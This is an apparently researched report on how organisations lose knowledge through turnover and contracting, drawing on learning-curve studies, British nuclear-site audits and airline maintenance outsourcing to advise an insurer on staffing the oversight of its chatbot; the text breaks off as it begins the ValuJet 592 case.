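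Red-teaming depends heavily on skill, but much of that skill is general. An experienced attacker brings it from other systems, so when they leave, the host loses nothing it had before they came. The host can, however, lose knowledge of what the attacker tried on its system, including the attempts that failed. A log can preserve most of this if the host asks for one, though it will rarely include the attacker's hunches about where to look next.

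Triage, the sorting of incidents by urgency, usually comes with a form and severity levels, but choosing the level probably still takes experience. The weapons laboratories had a similar routine. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a warhead part, it sent a report to experienced designers, who decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s designers at one laboratory, Livermore, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of warhead. A newcomer working from the triage documents alone should do well on the clear cases, so the insurer should test mostly the borderline ones. The results will go out of date, since some of the borderline cases will change when the model does.

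Release decisions have the most formal documents, such as test thresholds and required sign-offs, and the objection is weakest here. The tests settle the easy decisions, leaving the rest to the people in charge. OpenAI has decided to let testers' impressions block a launch, so even its standard process openly relies on unwritten judgment. Releases are also infrequent, so a successor gets few chances to practise. One employee at the insurer approves every update. The head of oversight has no leaving date and would get a low total, but the post would probably score 5. That score is a strong reason to keep the post in-house and to have a deputy sit in on the next few decisions.

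## Estimating how fast knowledge fades

The insurer's scores rank its posts, but a manager deciding how much to spend on a handover also wants to know how soon a loss would show and how large it would be. Economists have estimated this for factories, where output is easy to count, and later for ambulance crews, surgeons and shops, but apparently nobody has done so for AI oversight. The estimates differ greatly, and the reasons are more useful to the insurer than any single number.

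### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

When a factory makes the same product repeatedly, each unit tends to take less labour than the one before. The usual formula for this learning curve is y = aQ^(−b), where y is the hours needed for the latest unit, Q is the number of units made so far, a is the hours the first unit took, and b sets how steeply the hours fall. If b is 0.32, every doubling of Q cuts the hours by about a fifth. If the first unit took 100 hours, the second would take about 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.

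Q can only go up, so the formula assumes that a factory never forgets anything. To allow for forgetting, economists replace Q with a stock of experience, K:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here t is the month, q(t) is that month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of last month's stock that remains this month. If λ is 1, K is the same as Q. If λ is 0.75, a ship finished last month counts as three-quarters of a ship today, and one finished two months ago counts as 0.75 × 0.75, or a little over half.

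Suppose a yard builds ten ships a month and keeps 75% of its experience from one month to the next. Its stock of experience rises to 40 ships' worth, or four months of production, and stays there because the yard then forgets as much each month as it adds. If it keeps 96% (λ = 0.96), the limit is 250 ships' worth, or twenty-five months of production.

Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers use records of hours and output to find the value of λ that best explains the hours. If a yard goes through a quiet spell and then needs more hours per ship than expected from its total output, the estimated λ is below 1. Anything else that slows the work after a quiet spell can therefore be mistaken for forgetting.

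### Estimates from shipyards and aircraft factories

This line of research began with a study of the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, put λ at about 0.75 a month. At that rate, a yard would have about 3% of its experience left after a year without new work. With b at 0.32 on the curve, its next ship would take roughly three times as many hours as its last one before the stoppage.

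Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) applied the same idea to the L-1011, a Lockheed airliner, and found λ to be about 0.96. At that rate, 61% of the knowledge remains after a year, and the loss would add about 17% to the hours on the same curve. A host could ignore forgetting at this rate over a short gap between contracts, but not at the shipyards' rate.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, then re-examined the shipyards using records from the US National Archives. His estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". The new records let him account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches from one kind of vessel to another will need more hours for a while even if its workers remember everything, and a calculation that treats all ships as alike will count those extra hours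 as forgetting.

*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, gives a less drastic version of Thompson's result. It quotes the researcher César Hidalgo, who puts the original estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month and Thompson's at 3% to 6%, and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year.

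Strikes can show what happens when a workforce leaves and then returns. Three economists, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, compared production costs for the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, before and after a strike at each manufacturer. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had worked on the production line during the strikes, and the economists thought the supervisors' and managers' knowledge of production limited the damage. The strikers also came back, whereas contractors usually don't return once their engagement ends.

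### How much of the loss comes from people leaving

Contract staffing with high turnover is an obvious risk if knowledge fades mainly because people leave, but the type of contract hardly matters if the main cause is that people who stay get out of practice. Argote and colleagues tested whether turnover explained the forgetting by adding the shipyards' hiring and departure rates to their calculation, and found that these rates did not account for it.

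That check was weak, because a departure rate goes up by the same amount whether a yard loses its best foreman or someone who started last week, so the result offers little reassurance to a host with a fast-changing vendor team. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, could do better because they followed individual people. They studied ambulance companies in Mississippi, using nearly 140,000 runs to car crashes, falls and other injuries between 2001 and 2005, and records of each paramedic's earlier runs going back to 1991. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital.

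Ambulances suit this question because dispatchers send whichever crew is near and free. Experienced paramedics aren't assigned easier or harder patients than other paramedics, so a difference in their times probably reflects what they know.

An ambulance company kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves about 24% after a year. David and Brachet then separated the staff who stayed from those who had left. Staff who stayed kept 77% of their experience each quarter, while the company kept 37% of the experience of those who had left. When a novice replaced an average paramedic, departures accounted for about 62% of the forgetting and fading skills for the other 38%. Adding hiring and departure rates to the analysis, as the shipyard study had done, did not change these results. That method would have missed the effect of turnover in the ambulance data, and may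 well have missed it in the shipyards.

| Study | Work | Share of experience kept | Left after a year without new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 75% a month | 3% |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | 96% a month | 61% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships, with better records | 94–97% a month in Hidalgo's account, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly all |
| David and Brachet | Ambulance runs | 70% a quarter | 24% |

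People can lose experience quickly without getting much worse at the job. A paramedic with 50% more experience reached the hospital about 40 seconds sooner, on a journey that averaged 36 minutes. The harm from forgetting depends on how much experience helps, and nobody has measured that for reading chatbot conversations. Experience probably helps a little with ordinary replies and more with the odd cases that Marta picks out.

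There is also reason to expect judgment to last longer than speed. Most of these studies measure how fast people work, and David and Brachet note from earlier research that speed fades more readily than accuracy. They also note that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports a laboratory study in which people assembled and took apart a mechanical device and came back up to 114 days later. It similarly distinguishes skills of continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, where forgetting may be negligible, from procedures, such as operating a computer, where it may be considerable.

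Riding a bicycle was also one of Polanyi's examples of knowledge that people can't put into words. If oversight judgment is anything like it, Marta could take a long break and still be good at her job. The insurer would lose that judgment mainly if she left. The engineer's knowledge of which commands to run might fade within months of disuse, but the engineer could write it down.

### Contractors who work for several clients

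A host may hope that a contractor's experience elsewhere will make up for a short time on its own system. Heart surgeons in Pennsylvania are a good test of this, because most worked under contract and many operated at more than one hospital in the same few months. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used records of more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), frames the question around freelancers, whose performance people often assume carries over from one client to the next.

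Huckman and Pisano compared the number of operations a surgeon had done in the previous quarter at a given hospital with the number done elsewhere. They adjusted for how ill the patients were and for the surgeon's and the hospital's earlier results. A typical increase of about 18 operations at the hospital was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the chance that a patient would die there, from a predicted 1.8%. A typical increase in operations elsewhere was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

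One surgeon's patients had a death rate of 0.7% at one hospital and 3.6% at another, after adjustment for how ill they were. This was one of a few extreme cases chosen to show how far one person's results could vary.

This doesn't mean that contract surgeons were worse. Patients of surgeons who divided their time between hospitals died slightly more often than patients of those who didn't, but the difference could easily have been chance. Contract surgeons also had years of training that plainly worked at any hospital. The result concerns only the extra benefit of recent practice, which seems to have stayed at the hospital where the surgeon gained it.

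Why it stayed is less certain. A surgeon who operates often at one hospital gets to know its nurses, equipment and routines, but also brings in a lot of money and may get the best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano controlled for the surgeon's share of the hospital's operations, a rough measure of influence, experience at the hospital still mattered, but its advantage over experience elsewhere was no longer statistically significant.

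For an AI oversight team, the surgeon results support counting only time on the host's own system, as the insurer's map does. A red-teamer who has attacked twenty chatbots has general skill, but the twentieth engagement elsewhere probably adds little to their knowledge of the host's chatbot. The results also suggest a disadvantage to sharing staff between clients. Huckman and Pisano estimated that a surgeon who did 60% of operations at one hospital and 40% at others could reduce a death rate of 3% by about 0.3 percentage points by moving them all to the first. A reviewer who works two days a week for the insurer and three for another client may learn the insurer's chatbot more slowly than the total of five days suggests.

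The comparison with operating theatres is limited because the surgeon came and went while the nurses and technicians were the hospital's own employees. It fits an agency engineer working among the insurer's staff better than a vendor's team, in which everyone may be new at once, or a rater who works alone and has no colleagues to get used to.

### Turnover where people follow procedures closely

A study of retail stores gives some support to the earlier objection that standardised work makes staff interchangeable. Ton and Huckman, in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), followed turnover at the stores of a large American retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores that lost more staff had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced where managers tolerated departures from the company's standard procedures, but higher turnover did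 no detectable harm where managers insisted on them.

Ton and Huckman limited their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. A contract reader who rates ordinary chatbot replies does that kind of work, so a vendor's turnover is less of a risk to a host that can check whether the vendor follows the guidelines. For decisions the guidelines don't cover, such as whether to escalate Marta's life insurance conversation, the stores with loose procedures are the closer comparison. Contractors who move between clients also face a problem the stores didn't have, because each client has its own procedures and those learned at one may be wrong at the next.

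Some turnover may even help. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) used data from 30 divisions of one agency and found that, for closely prescribed tasks, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. Perhaps a few newcomers replace people who were a poor fit for the job, or question habits that everyone else has stopped noticing. Zubanov's *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* reports that more than 150 studies of turnover have found a variety of patterns. It found some benefits in one of two retail firms and none in the other, and the costs were larger than the benefits in both. A host that wants new perspectives would therefore do better to bring in a few newcomers than to rely on a vendor's high turnover.

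### Whether failures leave a longer memory

The factory formula treats every unit of output as equally instructive. An insurer would expect its staff to have learned more from the flood error than from a thousand correct answers, and to remember it longer. In a 2010 study of organisations that launch satellites, rockets and shuttles into orbit, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that the organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failure faded more slowly.

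In a CU Denver news release, Desai said that knowledge from success was "often fleeting" while knowledge from failure "stuck around for years". He warned that managers may respond to a failure by firing people or replacing the whole workforce. If the finding is right, a host that drops its vendor after a bad incident may be sending away the people who have just learned the most. The new vendor's staff may have been through incidents with other clients, but the evidence on surgeons gives little reason to count on that experience carrying over.

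There is serious doubt about this finding, however. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that the standard method produced strong evidence of learning even on artificial data in which no learning took place. This kind of error can arise when a company fails in four of its ten launches purely by chance. If three of the failures came in the first five launches, only one is left for the last five, so comparing the last five with the company's overall record will show an improvement after a bad start. The researchers applied an improved method to data on liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

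Findings about liver transplants may not apply to rocket launches, and the criticism doesn't prove that launch companies learned nothing. But an insurer shouldn't assume that its staff will remember an incident because it was dramatic. Even if the memory lasts, only the people who were there have it at first, and the lessons of offshore oil accidents have often failed to reach other people.

### The chance that someone on shift was there

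How long a team retains knowledge of an incident depends heavily on turnover, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate. Suppose two teams have the same incident on the same day, and both fill every vacancy. One loses 1.5% of its staff each month and the other loses 8%, both invented rates.

After 18 months, 0.985^18, or 76%, of the original staff remain in the steadier team, and 0.92^18, or 22%, remain in the other. If a shift has three people chosen at random, the chance that none of them was there for the incident is 0.24^3, or a little over 1%, in the steadier team and 0.78^3, or 47%, in the other. The chance that at least one was there is therefore 99% in the steadier team and 53% in the other.

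| | Loses 1.5% a month | Loses 8% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Original staff left after 18 months | 76% | 22% |
| Chance that one person on duty was there | 76% | 22% |
| Chance that a shift of three includes someone who was there | 99% | 53% |

The second team would need about seventeen people on a shift to match the first. The middle row also matters, because many contract reviewers work through a queue alone, with no colleague nearby who might remember.

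In the insurer's example, nine of the vendor's fourteen readers left in a year. If all nine were there when the year began, the vendor lost readers at about 8.2% a month, close to the second team's rate. At that rate, 21% of today's readers would still be there in 18 months, and a shift of three would have about a 51% chance of including at least one of them.

The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, whatever their length of service. Real teams often have a core of people who stay and a few posts that keep changing hands. In a team of ten where five people never leave and the other five posts lose 16% a month, average turnover is still 8%, but 52% of the original staff remain after 18 months. A shift of three has a 93% chance of including at least one of them, because otherwise all three people would have to be replacements in the changing posts. A host that knows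 only its vendor's average turnover could therefore be too pessimistic, so it should also ask which people left.

Most of the other assumptions make the estimate too optimistic. It assumes that everyone present at the incident understood it, remembers it 18 months later, would recognise a similar case and would speak up. It also assumes that shifts are drawn at random, so a team that puts its newest people on nights will do worse at night than estimated. A host can change these odds by scheduling people deliberately or writing the incident up well, so the figures are most useful for deciding whether to do either.

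### When a new model makes old knowledge obsolete

The shipyards kept building much the same ship, whereas an AI developer may replace a model several times in the period covered by the shift calculation. David and Brachet point out that new technology reduces the value of everyone's past experience, including that of the people who stay, so losing experienced staff does less harm. Benkard found some evidence for this in the L-1011 airliner, where experience with one version carried over only partly to the next.

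The ambulance figures illustrate how much this might matter. After a quarter, a paramedic who stayed retained 77% of their earlier experience, while the company retained 37% of what a departed paramedic had known. If a new model halved the value of everything people knew about the old one, those shares would fall to about 38% and 18%, and the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 20. The halving is an assumption, and ambulance work is very different from reviewing chatbots. But it is clear enough that a new model would reduce the disadvantage of using contractors, because an employee of five years and a contractor of five weeks would both have to learn its quirks.

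Marta's knowledge of the model's quirks loses the most value and her judgment the least. Her memory of incidents falls in between, because its value depends on what caused each one. The outdated leaflet behind the flood error was in the insurer's own files, so any model that read it could repeat the mistake. Customers' habits, such as pasting in long email chains, will also carry over.

Old knowledge can also mislead. A reviewer who spent two years watching for one weakness may keep looking for it after it is gone and miss the one that replaced it. The insurer could test each new model on the old failures, keep warning staff about those that recur and mark the rest as out of date. If the flood error no longer occurs even with the outdated leaflet in place, the team could reconsider the filter.

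Frequent model replacement creates a need for experienced people that a stable product wouldn't, because someone has to notice when the new model behaves differently from the old one in a way no test covers. That is hard for anyone who never used the old one. The OpenAI testers who felt that the April update to GPT-4o was slightly off were presumably comparing it with earlier versions. A team hired the week before the launch could have run the same automated tests, but it would have had little basis for that comparison.

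## Deciding what to keep in-house: evidence from nuclear sites

To have someone on hand who can compare a new model with the old one, a host has to decide which work its own staff must keep doing. Britain's nuclear operators faced a similar decision in the 1990s, when they cut staff and handed work to contractors. Inspectors later examined two of these operators closely and found weaknesses that the current British rule addresses.

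### Dounreay

Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, was once Britain's centre for developing fast-breeder reactors, which can make more fuel than they use. By the mid-1990s its main job was to dismantle its closed reactors and deal with the waste. The operator, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), had come to see its core tasks as planning, procurement and contract management.

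*U.K. Privatization of Decommissioning and Radioactive Waste Management Services* describes UKAEA's plan to transfer four teams, 154 people in all, to private companies on contracts of about five years. Collett and Beackon wrote the paper at WasteChem, a company that bid for the work. Two of the teams worked at Dounreay. One, of about 95 people, maintained equipment in the fuel cycle area, where the site processed nuclear fuel, and the other, of 19, looked after a closed reactor and its waste. UKAEA wanted contractors to gain experience so that more of them could compete for later work. Moving knowledge out of the organisation was therefore part of the plan. The nuclear inspectors who had to approve each transfer mainly wanted to establish who would be in control.

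In May 1998, a contractor digging ducts for the telephone company BT cut through the main power cable to the fuel cycle area at Dounreay. According to The Herald's *Major scare at Dounreay*, the main and back-up supplies were both out from 9pm until 1pm the next day. The ventilation stopped and 300 non-essential staff had to leave. Battery-powered equipment kept monitoring what the plants released. A UKAEA spokeswoman told The Independent that the cable seemed to have broken in two places, so the back-up power never reached the plant. Managers waited an hour before declaring an emergency (Arthur, 1998, *Dounreay officials order shake-up of key safety jobs*).

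The accident is weak evidence against contracting. The digger driver was working on telephone ducts, which was not the transferred teams' work, and an employee could have cut the cable too. If the layout of the power supply was at fault, as critics alleged, the fault had probably existed for years. Even so, UKAEA responded by reversing some of its contracting before the inspectors arrived. It moved 20 managers from contractors' payrolls to its own and set out to hire 40 more engineering staff.

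Fifteen inspectors visited Dounreay in June, 14 from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate and one from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (Mowat, 1998, *N-plant criticised in report*). Their remit, which a minister set out in Hansard (1998), included "the effects of contractorisation", and they made 143 recommendations. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* reports their main conclusion, that four years of organisational change had "so weakened the management and technical base at Dounreay" that the site was poorly placed to carry out its own decommissioning.

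Those changes were a loss of experienced staff, a shift towards contractors and blurred responsibility for safety, according to Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient* (1998). The inspectors did not object to contractors as long as UKAEA controlled what they did. But UKAEA had delegated control "too far" and was no longer an intelligent customer, because it could not understand the safety significance of the contractors' work. The inspectors also suspected it of running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks", as The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reported, although they judged the site safe for now.

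Some of the problems were older than the contracts. For ten years, almost nobody had worked on dismantling a reactor that closed in 1977, a delay that began well before the four years of change. Managers also tended to measure themselves against their own standards, and staff complained that senior managers rarely walked around the plant. The audit therefore can't show how much of the weakness came from contracting.

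Recovery was slow and expensive. Two years after the audit, the regulators had fully closed only nine of the 143 recommendations, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. UKAEA's press release *DOUNREAY Praised For Implementing Nearly 143 Recommendations For Improvement* reports that its own workforce at the site grew 42%, from 817 to 1,158, in a little over three years. Annual spending rose from less than £100 million to between £140 million and £150 million. The last recommendations were closed by April 2008, according to *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site*, but many of those concerned long-term plans for waste, so rebuilding the staff's knowledge took less than the full ten years.

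### British Energy

The government privatised Britain's newer nuclear power stations in 1996 under a holding company, British Energy. One subsidiary ran six stations in England and another ran two in Scotland, and both cut staff before and after the sale. In spring 1999 a team of inspectors, some with experience of similar audits such as the one at Dounreay, interviewed more than 250 people at the two subsidiaries and their main contractors. The campaign group NIRS (2000) later submitted the inspectors' report to American regulators to try to block a reactor purchase by a company that British Energy half owned.

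The English subsidiary had planned on "doing less, with less", but the work did not shrink when staff left. It therefore hired contractors, some of whom were former employees who had just taken voluntary severance. The remaining staff had to supervise the contractors as well as do their own jobs. Nobody had worked out the minimum set of skills the company needed, so managers did not know when to stop cutting. In several specialisms only one expert was left.

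The Scottish subsidiary kept a register of qualified people for each technical role, and the inspectors welcomed it. In some areas, however, the register listed only contractors.

Both companies had a rule meant to prevent this, under which a manager could release someone only after meeting certain conditions, such as having a trained replacement ready. The inspectors found that "provide a trained replacement" had sometimes become "provide training", which a manager could promise and never finish. Some managers had signed the forms after the person had gone. A host that copies the rule should have someone other than the manager confirm that the replacement can do the job before the leaver's last day.

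Supervision is also easy to leave out of a staffing plan. Suppose four employees each spend five days a week testing updates to a chatbot, for a total of 20 days. Their employer replaces three of them with agency workers, and the fourth spends a day a week supervising each one. The team now does 17 days of testing a week, and the remaining employee, who has to judge the results, does only two of them. The insurer's testing team has the same mix of one employee and three agency workers.

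The inspectors also found much to praise. Staff were committed to safety, managers had spread knowledge of reactor graphite beyond the one remaining expert, and some groups thought the cuts had sharpened their focus. The inspectors found no immediate threat to the stations' safety and did not establish that lost knowledge had caused any incident. In one of their 103 recommendations, they asked the Scottish company to review its incidents to check whether any had this cause.

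The audit is therefore good evidence that the companies had become vulnerable, but not that they had become more accident-prone. The inspectors considered the vulnerability so serious that they demanded British Energy stop its planned staff cuts until it could show that its forecasts of future work were reliable. Both subsidiaries had to define and fill their minimum skills base, write a policy on when to use contractors, and plan for the loss of important contractors. The English company also had to rebuild its in-house expertise in radiation chemistry and hire more staff to assess reactor structures, reversing a trend towards contractors.

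### Plants that rely on contractors and run safely

Nuclear plants routinely use contractors. *Safety-Related Contractor Activities at Nuclear Power Plants* (Chockie, 2005), a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, reports that a plant may bring in 500 to 2,000 of them during a planned shutdown. France has run more than fifty power reactors for decades with contractors doing much of the maintenance, and none has had a partial meltdown since the one at Saint-Laurent in 1980. The two older reactors at Olkiluoto in Finland, which also bring in contractors for their yearly shutdowns, have run since around 1980 without a serious accident.

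This record shows that plants can operate safely while relying heavily on contractors, but not that doing so is harmless. Serious accidents are so rare that a plant could become considerably less safe and still go decades without one. The record also covers only operation, not construction. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists the building of new reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland among projects where decisions about contractors contributed directly to incidents or near misses.

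In a chapter of *Contracting and Safety*, Hayes and Tillement's collection of studies on outsourcing in dangerous industries, Nicolas Dechy and Alexandre Largier describe planned shutdowns they observed at French power stations. The operator fixed the list of maintenance work four months ahead, then added many new items. Some jobs took two or three times the planned effort, and people without the right qualifications sometimes did them to keep to the schedule. Contractors made it possible to exceed the original staffing limits, some of which were there for safety.

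Another chapter, by Stéphanie Tillement and Geoffrey Leuridan, describes an unnamed nuclear plant where contractors made up about half the workforce. In 2016 its managers decided to outsource the running of a workshop that collects and packages radioactive waste. They thought of the job as cleaning up and chose a contractor that was good at that, but it turned out to be mostly managing an unpredictable flow of waste from other workshops. The managers who wrote the job description were too far from the work to know this. The insurer could make the same mistake if its purchasing department wrote the vendor's contract without asking Marta what reading conversations involves.

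Hayes and Tillement conclude that outsourcing is "neither always bad nor good" for safety, and that its effect depends on the situation and on how well the two sides work together. Their book consists mainly of case studies, which can explain how things go wrong but not how often. Tillement and Leuridan note that most earlier research linked outsourcing to worse safety, so the book's neutral conclusion doesn't mean the evidence is evenly balanced. A close relationship doesn't guarantee safety either. In Japan, the railway operator and its contractors work together for years on the design of bullet trains, and this arrangement seems to have contributed to the only serious bullet train accident.

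Chockie reviewed incidents involving contractors and found that the most common cause was a lack of supervision by the plant's operator. Operators generally had suitable procedures but didn't carry them out well. They also wrongly assumed that people had the necessary skills, and contractors rarely had any financial incentive to report a concern. Chockie drew on a 2004 forum held by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, where regulators, operators and contractors discussed the same problems. Because the review concentrated on incidents involving contractors, it can't show whether employees working without contractors would have had fewer incidents.

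### What did the damage

At both British operators, contracting coincided with staff cuts, haste and weak supervision, so their effects are hard to separate. The order of events at British Energy helps a little, because the cuts came first and contractors then filled the gaps. A company that made the same cuts and hired nobody would have lost the same experts and left more work undone. Some of the contractors had just left British Energy's staff, so for a while they knew the stations as well as they had as employees. Dounreay's plan would similarly have moved whole teams along with their work.

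The recovery at Dounreay also suggests that having contractors on site was not the main problem. In early 2002 there were still about 1,000 contractors there at any one time, 46% of everyone on site, and about £80 million of the site's yearly budget went on contracts. By then the regulators had accepted UKAEA's response to 89 of the recommendations. UKAEA had many more staff of its own than before, and about 50% more money. Both grew together, so nobody can say which mattered more.

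Contracting itself does seem to cause some harm. The British Energy inspectors warned that specialists lose important details without "hands on" practice, so employees who only manage other people's work gradually become worse at judging it. The contractor can also move the people who have the know-how to a different client. Chockie notes that few organisations are willing or able to take work back once they have outsourced it. These effects build up over years, whereas the savings appear in the first budget, so a host that judges a contract after twelve months will probably be too optimistic.

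Loss of practice may matter sooner in AI oversight than at nuclear sites, because an employee who last tested a chatbot two years ago may never have used the current model.

### The rule in Britain today

A British nuclear operator can hire contractors for safety work but can't hand over its responsibility for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects it to maintain a core safety capability, meaning enough knowledgeable, experienced staff of its own to keep control of safety at all times. Part of that core must be able to act as an intelligent customer, which includes recognising when work is needed and setting suitable standards for it.

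The operator also keeps a formal list of every post that could affect nuclear safety, which ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) covers. The operator uses the list to check whether it has enough competent people and to compare against any proposed reorganisation. The insurer's table of who does which task is a simple version of this list. The table also needs to record how many people each task requires, because listing only current staff can make a shortage look normal.

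An embedded contractor, whom the operator trains, assesses and supervises like an employee, can belong to the core and even act as the intelligent customer. ONR still regards employment as generally the most secure way to staff the core. An operator that relies on people it doesn't employ has to justify the mix and show that it will always have enough competent staff, even if some leave together. Sweden goes further and requires the people who operate a reactor to be permanent employees.

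ONR never counts the company that designs a new reactor as part of the operator's core, however long the two work together. For the insurer, the equivalent is the developer of the model behind its chatbot. The developer may know far more about the model than anyone at the insurer, but it can't be the one to decide whether the chatbot is safe for the insurer's customers.

It is less clear how much the in-house core needs to know. The British Energy inspectors suggested asking whether an operator could do the work itself and when it last did so. ONR's current guide is more lenient about specialised analysis, which the operator need not be able to carry out. But the operator must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge the contractor and itself present the safety argument to the regulator. A small company that uses someone else's AI model could meet this standard but might never meet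 the older one.

### Applying the rule to AI oversight

Nuclear licensing rules don't apply to an insurer running a chatbot, so it would have to impose such a rule on itself. The questions below adapt ONR's guidance to a single oversight task. Nobody has tested them in AI oversight, but a manager has to give reasons to answer them.

1. Does the task set a standard or accept someone else's work? If so, people in the core should do it.
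2. Does it depend on knowledge of this particular system that would take months to replace? If so, it also belongs in the core. An embedded contractor may do it if at least one employee can do it too.
3. If someone did the task badly, would anyone notice before a customer came to harm? If not, keep it in the core until there is a reliable check.
4. For a task that could go to a contractor, which employee will specify it and judge the result, and when did that person last do some of it? If there is no such person, the host isn't ready to contract it out.

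| Task | Sets standards or accepts work? | Needs long knowledge of the system? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Yes | Some | Employees, with outside advice |
| Designing tests | Partly | Yes, for tests based on past failures | Employees choose what to test; contractors can write cases |
| Running tests | No | Little | Contractors, with an employee checking a sample |
| Triaging incidents | Yes, when closing a case | Yes | Employees or embedded contractors |
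| Deciding on release | Yes | Yes | Employees |

Setting a threshold means deciding how bad a test result must be for the insurer to hold back an update. Suppose it blocks any update that gets even one of 200 test questions about floods wrong. A chatbot that gets 1.5% of such questions wrong would still pass about one time in twenty, and if customers ask 10,000 flood questions a month, it would give them about 150 wrong answers. A consultant can do this calculation and report what thresholds other companies use, but an employee has to decide whether 150 is acceptable and be able to explain why. The insurer's table has no row for this task. Perhaps the people who installed the filters and wrote the tests chose the thresholds, and some of them have already left.

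Employees and contractors can share the work of designing tests. A vendor can write good general tests, such as checking whether the chatbot reveals personal details, but it won't think to test an outdated leaflet or a long email chain unless someone tells it about the flood error and the quirk that Marta noticed. The British Energy inspectors wanted in-house experts to be able to spot what was missing from a safety document, and employees need to be able to do the same with a set of tests. Employees should therefore decide what the tests cover and keep the list of past failures they are based on, even if contractors write every question.

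Running the tests is the easiest task to contract out. The employee who leads the insurer's testing can check the work by repeating a sample and comparing the results, which is much simpler than inspecting a repair done in someone else's workshop. With three agency workers to supervise, that employee may have only two days a week for these checks. They should spend part of that time personally reading the failed tests, because they wouldn't learn from a summary such as "97% passed" that all the failures involved bereaved customers.

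Closing a case during triage means accepting that it doesn't matter, and nobody may look at it again. At the insurer, the vendor's team leader does much of this triage by deciding which conversations reach Marta. The vendor directs and assesses the leader's work, so the leader isn't an embedded contractor. The insurer could bring the job in-house, or train and assess the leader as it would an employee. In the meantime, Marta could read a random sample of the conversations that the vendor did not pass on.

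The agency engineer who runs the filters is closer to the core. The engineer has worked under the insurer's daily direction for forty months and could qualify as embedded once the insurer had assessed them as it assesses its own staff. The weak point is that the contract ends in March, and nobody else will then know which alerts are false alarms. British Energy's Scottish subsidiary aimed to have two qualified people for each post, at least one of them an employee, a target the inspectors called a minimum.

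The decision to release an update should stay with an employee. ONR's definition would allow an embedded contractor to be part of the core that makes such decisions, but an employee is the safer choice because someone has to answer for the result after the contract ends. An external evaluator can still give independent advice. At the insurer, the head of oversight already makes this decision but sees only test summaries and a weekly report. That is too little for an intelligent customer, who needs to be able to challenge the testers.

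Keeping release decisions in-house also leaves the insurer relying on one person, the weakness that worried the inspectors at British Energy. The deputy who sits in on the next few decisions should therefore make at least one of them while the head of oversight watches.

ONR considers an operator's board the ultimate intelligent customer and expects its members to be trained for the role. The insurer's directors could ask the head of oversight to explain a recent release without the agency testers in the room, including which test results were doubtful and why they were acceptable.

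## Checking contracted work: evidence from aircraft maintenance

A host that keeps the important decisions in-house still has to check the quality of its contractors' work. American airlines have decades of experience doing this, because they send much of their maintenance to outside companies but stay responsible for it. Investigators and auditors have documented in unusual detail how the airlines' checks failed.

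### How airlines contract out maintenance

A repair station is a business that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified to work on aircraft or their parts. An airline that uses one remains primarily responsible for keeping its aircraft fit to fly, and the station must follow the airline's maintenance procedures. The airline audits the station before giving it major work and periodically afterward. For the biggest jobs, it also posts representatives there. The FAA inspects the airline and the station separately, and the station audits itself and its suppliers.

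The US Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, reported in *Air Carriers' Outsourcing of Aircraft Maintenance* (2008) that the share of major airlines' maintenance spending that went to contracted work rose from 37% in 1996 to 64% in 2007. The contracted share of heavy checks, which involve taking an aircraft apart and last up to seven weeks, rose faster. Nine large airlines contracted out 34% of their heavy checks in 2003, 38% in 2004 and 71% in 2007. American Airlines, then the largest US carrier, was not among the nine and did its own heavy checks.

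The growth later levelled off. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2016) put the contracted share of spending at 58% to 64% each year from 2010 to 2014, for a larger group of 28 airlines. Airlines told the GAO they did most light, routine maintenance themselves and contracted out more complicated jobs when that was cheaper. An AI company that contracts out its rating and keeps its investigations in-house does roughly the opposite.

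### ValuJet 592

On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to a fire among boxes of old oxygen generators in the cargo hold. These steel cylinders supply oxygen to passengers' masks in an emergency. Pulling a pin starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and can heat the outside of the cylinder to about 500°F (260°C).

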